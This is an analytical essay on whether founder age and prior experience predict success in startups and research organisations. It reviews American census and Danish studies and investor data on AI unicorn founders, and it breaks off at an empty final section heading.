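# Founder age and prior experience as predictors of success in startups and research organisations

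## The belief in young founders and how researchers test it

Economists have long asked which traits of a founder, meaning a person who starts an organisation and works in it, predict success. These traits include age and earlier experience, either in the same line of business or in previous ventures. Popular opinion, above all in the American technology industry, favours youth. *Age and High-Growth Entrepreneurship* (Azoulay, Jones and colleagues, 2018) used tax and census records covering 2.7 million American founders and found instead that the founders of the fastest-growing companies were on average 45 when they started. The journal version (Azoulay, Jones and colleagues, 2020) gives the same figure.

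These findings may also matter outside business. If a 26-year-old alignment researcher is thinking of starting a research organisation, funders and senior colleagues have to decide whether to encourage her to do it now, and how much weight to give studies of startups.

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, and how to detect when they do not. Some researchers test whether a model will mislead the people who evaluate it. Others study a model's internal calculations to try to work out how it arrives at an answer. Many work at AI companies or universities, and others at small independent organisations funded largely by grants. Much writing about the field uses the broader term "AI safety".

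The founder of an AI safety research organisation has jobs that a researcher on someone else's team does not. Marius Hobbhahn, who had just founded Apollo Research, described them in *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023). The founder has to choose a research direction, though Hobbhahn thinks a new group can begin by replicating and extending other people's work. She has to raise money from what he then counted as five to ten funders close to the field, and from others with unfamiliar procedures. She also has to hire and supervise researchers and someone to run the office. He suggests that two to five people try it for half a year before they commit themselves. He also says that under most normal circumstances it is wiser to join an existing organisation and learn from its senior people. He argues for founding new ones on the grounds that alignment research is not in normal circumstances,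 a claim that alignment researchers disagree about.

Training programmes already have to decide how much experience founders need. MATS, a nonprofit that trains alignment researchers, announced a new track for founders in *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* (2026), and the track's mentors differ on this. According to MATS's *Founding and Field-Building*, one mentor wants applicants with something like five years at a leading consultancy, an early job at a startup that grew, or a record of running a fellowship. Another, Dewi Erwan of BlueDot Impact, is open to people from a wide range of backgrounds. He plans to have them choose a threat and develop a first strategy within one fellowship, so that they can use the strategy to recruit a team and raise money. Ryan Kidd of MATS argues in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) that the field needs many more founders, and discloses his own interest as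 a founder.

### Reasons for favouring youth, and for favouring experience

Azoulay and his co-authors open their paper with two quotations. The first is from Mark Zuckerberg, who was 22 and running Facebook when he told a Stanford audience in 2007 that "Young people are just smarter." According to Infopackets' *'Young People are Just Smarter,' Says Facebook CEO*, he was talking about whom startups should employ, and his evidence was that most chess masters are under 30. The second is from Paul Graham, co-founder of Y Combinator, an incubator (a programme that selects would-be founders and gives them training, advice or first funding). "The cutoff in investors' heads is 32," he told the *New York Times* in 2013, adding that after that age they become a little sceptical. Graham was describing what investors believe; his own view, which he had set out at length some years before, is more qualified.

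Graham (2006), in *A Student's Guide to Startups*, put the best age for a founder in the mid-twenties and listed five strengths of the young: stamina, poverty, rootlessness, colleagues and ignorance. Poverty is perhaps the most important. Most startups begin with a plan that turns out to be wrong, and nearly all that fail do so by running out of money, so founders who live cheaply have longer to find a better plan. Rootless people can move to wherever the industry is. Students are surrounded by possible co-founders, but by 30 the good ones have jobs they do not want to leave. Ignorance keeps founders from being put off by the difficulty. Successful founders repeatedly told Graham's colleague Jessica Livingston that they would never have started if they had known how hard it would be. Z Fellows (2026), a newsletter for founders, reprinted the list in January 2026.

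Azoulay and colleagues also list quicker minds, fewer family duties and a weaker attachment to established ways of thinking, which are the reasons people commonly give for youthful originality. Much of the belief's appeal comes from famous founders. NBER's *When It Comes to Entrepreneurs, Youth Isn't Everything* (2018) cites Bill Gates, who started Microsoft at 19, Steve Jobs, who started Apple at 21, and Mark Zuckerberg, who started Facebook at 19. Some investors have put money behind the belief. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, set up a fellowship that paid $100,000 to people under 23 who left their studies to start something.

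The arguments for older founders concern their knowledge, contacts and money. A young founder has probably never managed finance, sales or staff, and may not know what customers need or what regulators forbid. In some fields the technical knowledge alone takes a decade to acquire. Pierre Azoulay exaggerated this point in an interview for MIT News' *A business edge that comes with age*, saying that there is no such thing as a 25-year-old biotech entrepreneur because the work requires "a PhD and three postdocs". Vivek Wadhwa, who has surveyed technology founders, told Wired that founders must know how to run a company from the start and must inspire confidence in investors. Young people have also had less time to save, and lenders have less reason to trust them. Economists still disagree about how much a lack of personal wealth holds founders back, and a young founder can fill some of the other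 gaps by finding an older partner or hiring an expert.

These two sets of reasons conflict less than they seem to, because much of the disagreement is about the kind of work. Graham was writing about web software, where the main cost is the founders' own food and rent. He compared 25-year-olds with 21- and 32-year-olds, and said little about 45-year-olds. He conceded that the 32-year-old is probably the better programmer, that students should get more experience if all else is equal, and that very young founders tend to build things resembling class projects, which solve a problem nobody has. Azoulay was thinking of the whole economy, including biotech. Youth does little harm and may help when a venture is cheap to start and the rules have just changed, but it is a handicap when newcomers need years to learn what others in the field already know. Studies of software companies can't show which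 description fits alignment research.

### Counting successes and counting attempts

Before researchers could link tax records to census records, they estimated founders' ages from whatever lists they could get, and their results varied widely. Azoulay and colleagues collected several of these estimates. The mean age was 29 for winners of an award from TechCrunch, a technology news site, and 31 for entrepreneurs on two magazines' lists. It was also 31 in a study of 35 venture-backed companies worth a billion dollars or more, and 39 in a telephone survey by Wadhwa and colleagues of 502 technology and engineering companies with at least a million dollars in sales.

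Much of that spread probably comes from how each list was compiled. Journalists pick people who make a good story. Venture capitalists who prefer young founders fund more of them and value their companies more highly, so a list of highly valued companies reflects that preference. Only 28% of the firms that Wadhwa's team approached took part, and nobody knows how the others differed.

Evidence from award winners and billion-dollar companies is also flawed because it selects on the outcome. A sample containing only successes cannot show how often people of each kind succeed. Failures are often hard to find. In spring 2026, a contractor for MATS tried to list every organisation working on AI safety, and reported in *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026) finding a great many websites with a statement of the problem, a contact address and no sign of further activity. The people behind these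 websites were also founders, in a sense, but lists of notable founders will not include them.

The remedy is to count attempts as well, and this brings in a distinction that matters all through the subject. A group's success rate is the share of its founders who reach some stated outcome. Its share among the successful is a different number, because it also depends on how many of the group tried:

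share among the successful = share of all founders × (group's success rate ÷ overall success rate)

Suppose that 9,000 people in their forties and 1,000 in their twenties start companies, and that 90 of the older founders and 20 of the younger ones succeed. The older founders account for 82% of the successes, but the younger ones succeed twice as often (2% against 1%). A reader who knew only that most successful founders were in their forties might wrongly conclude that older founders were more likely to succeed. The opposite error is also possible, because a handful of famous young founders may come from a very large number of young people who tried.

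Azoulay told MIT News that venture capitalists respond to his results by saying that he studies one-in-a-thousand companies, while they look for one-in-a-million companies such as Apple or Google. They have a point, since a pattern among the top thousandth may not hold among the top millionth. But naming giant companies with young founders shows only that young people can build them, not that the pattern is different at that level. Working out how likely founders of each age are to succeed also requires knowing how many people of that age tried.

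Counting every attempt, including failures, does not help much if a study covers only people who passed a filter. This problem, called selection on entry, can hide the effect of a trait the filter rewarded. *Why to Not Not Start a Startup* (Graham, 2007) reported that at least four of the eight startups in Y Combinator's first batch had succeeded within two years. This is a true success rate because it counts the failures, but Y Combinator had selected all the founders. An incubator that values experience might admit a 22-year-old only if she is exceptional in some other way. Its young and old founders might then do equally well, and an analyst would conclude that experience makes no difference, when the admissions staff had already taken it into account.

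Graham's policy on students is a sharper example. By 2006 Y Combinator was telling undergraduates to wait until they had graduated, and funded only those "we can't talk out of it". Because those founders had ignored the advice, their record would be a poor guide to how students would do if someone had talked them into starting a company. The 26-year-old researcher whom a funder encourages may be more like a student who was talked into it.

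### Age, experience and cause

Even data on every founder cannot by itself separate the effect of age from the effects of generation and the state of the economy, because a person's age is the current year minus the year of birth. Among people who start companies in 2026, the 26-year-olds were born around 2000 and the 45-year-olds around 1981, so any comparison of ages also compares generations that learned different technologies and entered different job markets. A researcher can instead compare 26-year-olds from several different years, but then the state of the economy changes along with the generation. Since any two of age, birth year and current year determine the third, researchers have to assume that one of them has little effect or bring in other information.

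Years of work experience are closely tied to age. Most people leave education in their twenties and work from then on, so a founder of 45 has usually worked about twenty years longer than one of 25. Experience in the startup's own industry is easier to separate from age, because people change industries. If someone moves from banking to medical devices at 38 and starts a device company at 40, a researcher can compare her with a founder of the same age who has spent fifteen years in the device industry.

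If a study overcame these problems and found that older founders succeed more often, it would have found a predictor useful to investors, but not necessarily a cause. A 45-year-old with a good salary gives up more by leaving than a new graduate does, and so may leave only for an idea that looks strong. Older founders would then do better even if they had learned nothing from experience. Selection could also hide a benefit of age. If the most able people start companies at 25 and stay with them, those who start at 45 will be less able on average, and their results will understate what a very able person would gain by waiting. Azoulay told MIT News that knowledge, experience and connections probably all play a part, and that researchers need to study them separately. He also said that founders may simply get better at founding by doing it, though he and his colleagues could not establish this.

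### Three questions

People who argue about young founders often confuse three questions: who founds the successful organisations, which founders succeed more often, and whether a given founder would do better by waiting.

Researchers can measure what share of successful organisations were founded by people of each age. These shares correct a false picture of what founders look like, which matters to someone writing profiles of founders or to a young person who thinks 30 is too late to start, but they give a funder very little help in choosing between applicants.

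A funder needs to know who succeeds more often, but the answer is most useful when she knows nothing else about the applicants, because individuals differ a great deal within any age group. A reader who had heard Zuckerberg speak commented under Matt's *Mitch Kapor vs. Mark Zuckerberg* (2007) that he would take a 40-year-old Einstein over almost any young man. Graham has made the same complaint on behalf of the young, saying that employers overlook the best 22-year-olds because they know the average one is not worth much. A funder who has read an applicant's papers and talked to the applicant's colleagues already knows much of what age would have helped her guess.

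A 26-year-old thinking of founding an organisation wants to know whether she would do better by waiting. This is the hardest question to answer, because nobody can observe the same person both founding it at 26 and waiting until 36. Researchers come closest when they follow the same people through several ventures. Waiting can also take different forms. A founder who has spent ten years in a good alignment team will have very different knowledge from one of the same age who has spent them in an unrelated job.

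Some people who wait to found an organisation never do. Graham warned that a pleasant employer can lull people into staying for good, and that their friends meanwhile commit to other projects. Success rates among founders leave out the people who meant to found something and didn't. If a hundred researchers founded organisations now and one in ten succeeded, there would be ten good organisations. If all hundred waited and the success rate doubled, but only thirty ever founded one, there would be six. The other seventy people would have spent those years doing something else, quite possibly something useful.

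## How the odds of a high-growth company change with the founder's age

To calculate success rates, researchers have to find the founders of little-known companies too. Azoulay and colleagues did this by linking confidential American records. The Census Bureau's register of private employers gave them the number of employees at each firm every year. They counted a firm as new in the year it first appeared there with at least one employee, and they tracked its sites over time to avoid mistaking a reorganised old company for a new one. They used tax forms to identify each firm's owners and the people it paid, and Social Security records to find out when those people were born. They identified 2.7 million founders who started companies between 2007 and 2014.

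The researchers identified founders in two ways because American companies file different tax forms depending on their legal type. Partnerships and S-corporations, whose profits go straight onto the owners' own tax returns, file a form for every owner. In these firms, the researchers counted as founders the owners who also worked there, which excludes people who only invested. C-corporations, the type most venture-backed startups choose, file no such form, so the researchers used the three highest-paid people who joined in the first year. But if a 24-year-old founder pays herself almost nothing and hires several well-paid engineers in their forties, the data may omit her and count the engineers as founders.

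The study measures success mainly by how many employees a firm has five years after it starts, and picks out the top 5%, 1% and 0.1% of new firms. Because this requires five years of records, these results cover only firms that started from 2007 to 2009. The other measure is a successful exit, meaning that another company bought the firm or that the firm sold shares on the stock market. The study counts a firm as bought if all its sites passed at once to an older company with a different name. The census records show the change of owner but not the price.

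### Average ages and success rates

The average founder was about 42, and the average rises as the definition of success gets stricter. Azoulay and colleagues report these means:

| Founders of | Mean age at the start |
|---|---|
| All new firms | 41.9 |
| Top 5% of firms by growth | 42.1 |
| Top 1% | 43.7 |
| Top 0.1% | 45.0 |
| Firms with patents | 44.6 |
| Venture-backed firms in entrepreneurial hubs | 39.5 |

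Founders of the top 5% of firms were almost exactly the same age as other founders, so age seems to matter mainly for rare successes. Firms that reached an exit had the oldest founders, with a mean age of 46.7, according to Kellogg Insight's *How Old Are Successful Tech Entrepreneurs?* (2018). Benjamin Jones, a co-author of the paper, teaches at the business school that published this article. The article gives 45.0 as the mean for fast-growing technology companies, but in the paper it is the mean for the fastest-growing firms of every kind. Ages in technology were similar. Venture-backed firms in places such as Silicon Valley had younger founders, which may have as much to do with investors as with founders.

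These averages cover only successful founders, so they partly reflect how many people in their forties start companies. The paper therefore also reports success rates. A 50-year-old founder was 1.8 times as likely as a 30-year-old founder to reach the top 0.1%, and about twice as likely to reach a successful exit. The gap is smaller between founders of 25 and 40. According to Kellogg Insight, a 40-year-old founder is 1.3 times as likely as a 25-year-old to build a top firm, and 40-year-olds make up 3.0% of all founders, compared with 1.7% for 25-year-olds. Together these figures imply about 2.3 founders aged 40 for every founder aged 25 among the top firms (3.0 ÷ 1.7 × 1.3), mostly because more 40-year-olds start companies.

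The success rate rises unevenly with age. Founders under 25 very rarely reached the top 0.1%. The rate jumps at 25, stays roughly flat until 35, then climbs, and climbs again at 46. Jones told Kellogg that "the longer you've been around, the better your odds", which is a fair description of the whole working life but wrong about the decade after 25.

These ratios compare very small chances, since only one firm in a thousand reaches the top 0.1%. If a 30-year-old's chance were 0.7 in a thousand, a 50-year-old's would be about 1.3 in a thousand, and both would almost certainly miss. The exact ages at which the rate jumps are also uncertain, because very few people of any single age founded a top company. If the 2.7 million founders were spread evenly over the eight years, about a million of them started in 2007–2009, and roughly a thousand of those founded a company in the top 0.1%. At 1.7%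 of the total, 25-year-olds would account for fewer than twenty of that thousand, and chance alone could easily change a count that small by a quarter. The broad pattern of poor results in the early twenties and the best results after 45 is more trustworthy than a jump at a particular age.

### Choosing between 26 and 33

The curve is flat between the ages of 26 and 33. If it applied to someone deciding whether to found an organisation at 26 or at 33, her chance of an outstanding success would be about the same at either age, so her age would give her no reason to wait or to hurry. Age would matter if she were 22, since the results improve so much at 25, or if she were willing to wait until her forties.

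Jones thinks the myth of the young founder has pushed some young people into unwise risks and kept some older people from acting on their ideas. The point about unwise risks applies much better to a student than to a 26-year-old who would otherwise start at 33.

People may still learn something useful between 26 and 33, even though the curve is flat there, because the founders who started at 33 are different people from those who started at 26. If the ablest people start early, waiting improves a given founder's odds even though the curve doesn't rise. If people with good jobs leave them only for strong ideas, waiting may lower those odds instead. The curve doesn't show which effect is larger.

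The curve also combines founders who spent those seven years in the industry they were entering with founders who spent them elsewhere. In the same paper, founders with experience in the industry had much higher success rates, so the average for 33-year-olds could be a poor guide for either group.

### How well the result holds up

Azoulay and colleagues checked whether old-fashioned businesses accounted for the average age. They found no technology sector in which the average founder was under 38. Wireless carriers had the youngest founders, at 38.5, followed by data processing and hosting at 39.7 and software publishers at 39.8. The 100,000 founders in computer systems design, a category that includes many consultancies, averaged 40.1. Founders in basic chemicals averaged 47.9, and the roughly 50 founders in natural gas pipelines averaged 51.4. The order fits Graham's argument that youth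 is less of a handicap where products are cheap to build. But these averages include everyone who started a firm in each sector, even those who failed, so they don't show that younger founders do better in software.

The average age of founders varied little with the year their firms started. From 2007 to 2014, it stayed between 41.8 and 42.5 for all founders and between 43.0 and 43.4 for those in high-technology sectors. Measuring growth over three years instead of five made it possible to include successful firms that started as late as 2011. The founders of the top 1% of firms averaged 43.8 for firms that started in 2007 and 44.9 for those that started in 2011.

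They repeated the analysis for each legal type and each way of identifying founders. For C-corporations, they also used a Census Bureau survey in which owners report their ages, so they didn't have to guess from pay who the founders were. The survey was smaller, and they used it only for the top 1% of firms and broader groups, but the results were broadly similar. Ranking firms by sales also gave broadly similar results.

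Even the youngest founders of the top 0.1% of firms were well over 25 on average, which makes it less likely that young founders supply the ideas while older partners raise the average age. The youngest founder in each firm averaged 42.3 when founders were counted as the owners who worked in the firm, and 37.4 when they were counted as the three best-paid people.

Among owners who worked in the firm, the youngest founder of an ordinary startup averaged 42.7, slightly older than in the top 0.1%. The oldest founder averaged 44.6 in ordinary startups and 47.8 in the top firms. If the founders are instead taken to be the three best-paid people, both the youngest and the oldest were older in the top firms, but the difference was again larger for the oldest (51.4 against 46.0) than for the youngest (37.4 against 35.1). Perhaps fast-growing companies benefit from having one very experienced person.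 Or they may have larger founding teams, which usually have a younger youngest member and an older oldest one. If experience matters, a 26-year-old could get some of the benefit by finding an experienced co-founder, but the study doesn't test that.

### Criticism and limits

In *Old and not-so-rusty*, the economist Lukas Püttmann calls the paper excellent but has two main complaints. The first is that the firms in the main analysis started in 2007–2009, during the financial crisis. Banks and investors may have cut off money first to speculative companies with young founders, which would make older founders look better than they normally are. The results for later years don't satisfy him, because the economy was still recovering from the crisis.

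It is reasonable to worry that the financial crisis temporarily held back young founders, but the later results are some evidence against this. If it had, the average age of the most successful founders should have started to fall as credit returned. Instead, it rose by about a year between firms founded in 2007 and those founded in 2011. The figures for 2012–2014 can't resolve the question because they cover only who started companies, not who succeeded.

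Püttmann also suggests that people in their forties in those years may have had an advantage specific to their generation. Many of them were young during the internet boom of the 1990s and may have started their first companies then. If so, people who are 45 in 2026 won't necessarily do as well. This is hard to rule out with data on companies started in only a few years.

He also objects to ranking companies by their number of employees. He says a company's value would be a better measure because it reflects the profits people expect it to make. WhatsApp had about 50 employees in early 2013, a year before Facebook bought it for $19 billion, so a ranking by employees can miss an enormous success. WhatsApp's founders were in their thirties when they started it, so the example doesn't particularly favour very young founders. The results for sales and exits partly address his objection, but neither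 measures what a company was worth.

The number of employees is an even worse measure of a research organisation's success, because a group of five can change how everyone else works while a group of fifty discovers nothing. Most of the firms in the data are also nothing like research organisations. Kellogg mentions nail salons and restaurants. Keeping only the fastest-growing firms removes most of the nail salons, but it still leaves any business that hired a lot of people quickly. The data cover only partnerships and corporations with owners, so they include no nonprofits.

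The data also end before the AI boom. The latest firms started in 2014, and the latest with five years of results started in 2009. None of these founders could use a language model to write software or do research, so the results can't show whether such tools help younger founders more than older ones.

### Denmark and the older studies

Shaw and Sørensen's Danish study, *Coming of Age* (2022), finds a similar peak in middle age but a different curve around it. They linked sales-tax records to information about the founders of firms started between 2001 and 2013, and followed each firm for up to six years. Their main sample has 131,451 firms, and the average founder was 38. If a firm had more than one founder, the statistics office recorded only the one with the highest salary, who was probably often the older partner.

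Among people who founded only one firm, those who started at about 41 had the highest sales. Shaw and Sørensen estimated the relationship with this equation, leaving out the terms for other characteristics:

log sales = 0.0867 × age − 0.0011 × age²

Sales peak at a founder age of 40.8, before rounding. According to the equation, a 26-year-old's firm sells about a fifth less than a similar firm whose founder was 41, and a 33-year-old's firm sells 15 to 20% more than a 26-year-old's. Sales fall slowly after the peak, and a 50-year-old's firm sells about a tenth less than a 41-year-old's.

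So the Danish figures, unlike the American ones, seem to give our 26-year-old a reason to wait. Part of the conflict comes from the method, because an equation with only age and age squared always produces a smooth hump and could not show a flat decade even if there was one. The two studies also measure different things. Shaw and Sørensen looked at typical sales, and their founders include self-employed people with no staff. They describe the average new founder as someone opening a dry cleaner's or a construction firm. A few more years may well help someone do that without changing their chance of building a one-in-a-thousand company.

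Shaw and Sørensen say that their age results are correlations. Their data ease Püttmann's worry about the financial crisis a little, because their main sales results stayed the same when they analysed firms from 2001–2008 and from 2009–2013 separately. However, those results mostly concern founders of more than one firm.

Older studies suggest a third pattern. Hao Zhao, a management researcher at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, told the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that a founder's chances gradually fall until about age 41 and then improve. This is nearly the opposite of the Danish curve. Zhao and his co-authors had combined 102 earlier studies, with an average of 600 entrepreneurs each, and found an overall correlation between age and success of only 0.02, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

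The fall and rise come from comparing different studies. In studies of mostly younger entrepreneurs, the older ones did slightly worse, and in studies of mostly older entrepreneurs they did slightly better. Those studies may also have differed in country, industry and many other ways, so this is weak evidence about how a person's chances change with age. The result also depended on how success was measured. Older founders had larger firms and better finances, but their firms grew more slowly and were no more likely to survive. Zhao and his co-authors think the slower growth is partly arithmetic, because a firm that starts with ten people has to hire ten more to double, while one that starts with two has to hire only two. Azoulay and his co-authors' ranking by number of employees may have the opposite bias, favouring founders who could afford more staff at the start.

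A correlation of 0.02 sounds as if it must contradict the American study, but it doesn't. Nearly all founders miss the top 0.1% whatever their age, so age can double the odds of getting there and still explain almost none of the differences between founders. Suppose the ages of American founders have a standard deviation of 11 years, which is a guess. The correlation between age and reaching the top 0.1% is then roughly the gap in mean age, divided by that spread, times the square root of the success rate:

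(45.0 − 41.9) ÷ 11 × √0.001 ≈ 0.009

That is even smaller than Zhao's figure. Investors looking for the one company in a thousand might still care about a difference in odds that does not show up in a study of 600 ordinary businesses.

### Following the same founders as they age

All of these comparisons are between different people, so they can't show whether any one founder gets better at it with age.

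Azoulay and his co-authors argue that extremely talented people, such as Bill Gates, Steve Jobs and other famous young founders, may succeed when very young and still improve with age. Gates could have been a better founder at 19 than almost any 45-year-old, and still have become a better one by 45. If so, famous young founders are no evidence against a general advantage of middle age. The argument shows that this is possible, but not that Gates actually improved.

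To look for evidence that founders improve with age, the researchers examined the share prices of Microsoft, Apple, Amazon and Google. For each year after a company went public, they calculated how many times its share price multiplied over the next five years, then plotted this against the founder's age. Wharton Magazine's *At What Age Do Successful Entrepreneurs Peak?* presents the result as showing that even famous founders who started in their twenties peaked later in life. The researchers are more cautious and treat it as anecdotal.

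Charts of companies' share prices against their founders' ages are limited evidence of whether founders improve with age. Share prices don't exist until a company joins the stock market, so the charts leave out the years in which these companies grew from nothing. Microsoft's begins when Gates was 30. Share prices also depend on thousands of employees, competitors and the mood of investors. Apple's chart plots its shares against Jobs's age, although he was away from the company from 1985 to 1997. By middle age, most of these founders had been running companies for about twenty years, so any improvement may have come from starting young.

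Shaw and Sørensen studied a larger group of founders in Denmark, where about 18% of the firms in their data belonged to people who founded more than one. They estimate that founders aged 25 had sales of about $93,000 in their first firm and $169,000 in their second, an increase of 82%. For founders aged 40, sales rose from $125,000 to $150,000, or 20%, so the younger founders sold less than the older ones in their first firm but more in their second. Sales still rose sharply when Shaw and Sørensen compared each founder's second firm only with that founder's first, so fixed differences in talent between people can't explain the increase.

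This is some of the best evidence for starting young, but it covers only founders who went on to start a second firm. When they did, 83% still had the first one running, and many probably founded the second because the first was doing well. Shaw and Sørensen call the young founders in this group "truly exceptional" and say they make up 9% of all founders. Of the people who started one firm before they were 30 and never founded another, only 24% kept it open for more than five years.

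## Why founders of the newest AI companies look younger

The American tax records end before the AI boom, and most figures about founders since then come from investors. In January 2026, Antler, a venture capital firm that backs companies at or near their start, published figures on the founders of unicorns, which are private companies that investors value at a billion dollars or more. The average age of AI unicorn founders peaked at 40 in 2020 and fell to 29 in 2024, according to Lichtenberg's (2026) Fortune article, *25 is the new 30 when it comes to AI founders*. Unicorn founders in general had been getting older for a decade, and by 2024 they averaged 33.

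*The Anatomy of Greatness* (Berge, 2026) reports a sample of 1,629 unicorns and 3,512 founders worldwide. Fridtjof Berge co-founded Antler, which has an interest in the subject because it recruits people to start companies and invests in them.

Press accounts differ on when the average founder age peaked. Lichtenberg puts the peak in 2020, while a CNBC report that Low (2026) reposted on his blog puts it in 2021. Berge's own summary gives no ages. The exact year matters less than the decision to start the comparison at a peak. Few AI companies reach a billion dollars in any one year, so the average probably varies a lot from year to year, and a comparison that starts at its highest point will exaggerate the fall.

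### Other counts of founders' ages

Antler's later *European Founder Report 2026* (Klink, 2026) covers 33 European unicorns founded since 2020. It separates software companies that earn a lot with little capital from research-heavy companies in defence, energy and frontier AI that need a great deal of it. The software founders were 31 on average when they started, and the research-heavy founders were 37. Of the research-heavy founders, 38.5% have PhDs, compared with 10% of the software founders, according to Tech.eu's *Antler research reveals Europe's unicorn boom is masking an early-stage funding crisis* (2026). A 26-year-old who wants to start an alignment research group probably has more in common with the research-heavy founders, at least in what she needs to know.

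Earlier in 2026, Antler gave another average age, 28, for founders of European AI unicorns started since 2020, according to Tech.eu's *Europe's AI-native founders are building faster — and younger — than ever*. Groups averaging 31 and 37 cannot combine to average 28, so the two reports must cover different sets of companies. The sets are also small and change fast. Antler's *European Founders Report 2025* (2025) counted only 14 European unicorns started since 2020 across all fields, including AI. At the 2.6 founders per company in Klink's larger sample, those companies would have about 37 founders. If they averaged 28, one new company with three 22-year-old founders would lower the average by nearly half a year.

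Other investors describe founders as experienced or getting older. SignalFire's *Unicorn DNA* (2026) covers more than 2,000 founders of about 800 American unicorns. Their average professional experience rose from 8.1 years in 2010 to 13.7 in 2025. A founder with 13.7 years of experience who began work at 22 would be about 36. In *The Average Founder Ages 6 Months Each Year* (2025), the venture capitalist Tunguz says he thinks AI founders are older than most because many first spent years on a PhD or in a large company's laboratory. His figures deserve less weight than SignalFire's because he gathered them by searching the web for public information.

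BusinessLIVE's *Experience counts as age is no limit for Unicorn founders* (2021) describes Ali Tamaseb's study of about 200 unicorns, whose founders were about ten years younger than the average of 45 in the census study. In China, two research institutes profiled the founders of 100 AI companies and found an average age of 38. Qianlong's *AI创业浪潮的主角，正从“经验派”转向“新生代”* (2026) reports that average, even though its headline describes experienced founders giving way to a new generation.

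| Founders of | Average age | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| European AI unicorns that started since 2020 | 28 | Tech.eu |
| AI unicorns worldwide, 2024 | 29 | Lichtenberg |
| European software unicorns that started since 2020 | 31 | Klink |
| All unicorns worldwide, 2024 | 33 | Lichtenberg |
| About 200 unicorns | about 35 | BusinessLIVE |
| European research-heavy unicorns that started since 2020 | 37 | Klink |
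| 100 Chinese AI companies | 38 | Qianlong |

Studies disagree partly because they measure founders' ages at different times. The Chinese report gives ages in 2026 (its youngest founder, born in 1998, is listed as 28), so a founder listed as 38 may have started at 32. Ilya Strebulaev, a finance professor at Stanford who tracks American unicorns, used founders' ages when their companies reached a billion-dollar valuation. About 44% were under 40 at that point, according to Gilson (2021). Startups have usually taken about seven years to reach that valuation, so many of those who were 40 or older began in their thirties. AI companies now take 4.7 years, by Antler's count. Even if people started companies at the same age as before, this would lower the average founder age at that valuation by more than two years.

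The most recent companies also get onto these lists only if they grew very quickly. SignalFire stopped counting at the end of 2025, so a company that started in 2012 had at least 13 years to reach a billion dollars, and one that started in 2024 had two at most. This could bias the average founder age in either direction, because a famous 45-year-old scientist can raise a billion-dollar round on reputation, and a 24-year-old with a popular app can raise one on sales.

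What counts as an AI company has also changed. In 2020, an AI company usually had to train its own models, which took specialists. Many AI companies started in 2024 build products on models that other firms sell. So part of the fall in founder age from 40 to 29 may come from comparing research-heavy companies with software companies, two groups whose founders differ in age by six years in Klink's figures.

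### Why the average age can fall without a change in the odds

All these counts include only companies that succeeded. Suppose 800 companies with young founders and 200 with older founders start in the same year, and eight of the first group and four of the second become unicorns. Young founders would then account for two thirds of the unicorns (8 of 12), but their success rate would be half that of older founders (1% against 2%).

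The average age can also fall while everyone's chances stay the same. Suppose AI tools make starting a company so easy that 1,600 young founders try the following year, again with a 1% success rate, while the number of older founders and their success rate don't change. Young founders then start 16 unicorns and older founders start four. If the young founders are all 26 and the older ones 42, the average age of a unicorn's founder drops from 31.3 to 29.2.

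A rush of young founders probably can't explain everything Antler found. If every founder in its data were either 26 or 42, an average age of 40 would mean that one in eight was young, and an average of 29 would mean that 13 in 16 were. If success rates hadn't changed, the ratio of young to older people starting AI companies would have had to grow about thirtyfold in four years, which is hard to believe. Some of the fall in average age may be due to chance or to a change in what counts as an "AI company". Investors may also have become more willing to fund young founders, or young founders may really have become more likely to succeed. Antler's averages aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

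Strebulaev warns against inferring causes from his counts. Nearly a fifth of the unicorn founders in his data attended Stanford, but he points out that many ordinary venture-backed companies also have a Stanford co-founder. He planned to compare unicorns with other venture-backed companies. This would add the failures his data lacks, but only among founders whom investors had already chosen to fund.

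The older evidence for young founders had the same weakness. Frick studied billion-dollar companies, 35 in all, whose founders averaged 31. Azoulay and colleagues also discuss a study by Ng and Stuart, in which founders typically started about five years after college, at around 27.

In a chart by the venture capital firm a16z, unicorn founders averaged about 40 by 2020 and randomly chosen founders about 35, according to Swipe File's *Unicorn Founders Now Average Age 40*. If these figures are right, older founders were over-represented among unicorn founders. But this is weak evidence, because software wrote Swipe File's description of the chart, and 40 is well above Antler's figure for all unicorn founders.

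### What investors look for

Investors' choices shape any list of unicorns, and even in the census data, venture-backed founders were younger than most founders. Venture-backed founders in New York were the youngest group in a comparison of three leading states, with an average age of 38.7, according to NBER.

Venture capitalists may see more young founders because younger people have a greater need for outside money. A 45-year-old with savings and existing customers can sometimes build a company without selling shares, in which case she doesn't appear in data on venture-backed firms.

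Young founders may also offer investors better value for money. Suppose a young founder has a 2% chance of building a billion-dollar company and sells a fifth of it for $1 million. An older founder has a 3% chance but also has other offers, so sells only a tenth for the same price. Ignoring later funding rounds, the investor's stake is worth $4 million on average with the young founder (2% × 20% × $1 billion) and $3 million with the older one (3% × 10% × $1 billion). A sensible investor would back the young founder even though she is less likely to succeed. A charitable funder doesn't have this reason to prefer her, because it owns no share of the organisation it supports.

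Investors may instead be making a mistake by funding young founders who remind them of Mark Zuckerberg. This mistake would be hard to detect from a list of unicorns, because investors also give the founders they believe in money, introductions and a high valuation in the next round.

American venture capitalists have also moved towards smaller and more frequent investments since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, according to *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* (Gupta, Qian and colleagues, 2026). Among venture firms that concentrate on the industries AI affects most, first rounds are about 12% smaller and the number of investments is about 8% higher, according to UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Generative AI is changing how startups scale*. Investors who place more small bets can back founders they would once have thought too inexperienced. This could bring more young founders onto the lists even if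 AI had not made them more capable.

A high valuation also does not mean that a company has succeeded. If an investor pays $50 million for 5% of a company, the press will call it a billion-dollar company, although nobody has offered a billion dollars for it. The investor's shares often carry guarantees that the founders' shares lack, so applying their price to every share overstates the company's worth. Strebulaev found in 2017 that some reported valuations exceeded fair value by as much as 196%. A valuation can also go years without being updated. Investors constantly reprice a few companies at the top, but most of the world's 1,700 or more unicorns are not getting new prices, according to PitchBook's *Q2 2026 Global Unicorn Tracker* (2026).

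Berge concedes that speculation drove many valuations in 2021, when a record 512 companies became unicorns. He thinks the AI companies are sounder because many have large revenues. Revenue at Lovable, a Swedish company in which Antler has invested, grew from $1 million to $100 million in eight months. Revenue is much better evidence of success than a valuation, but eight months is a short time, and an investor has an incentive to cite its best company.

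### Has AI made experience matter less?

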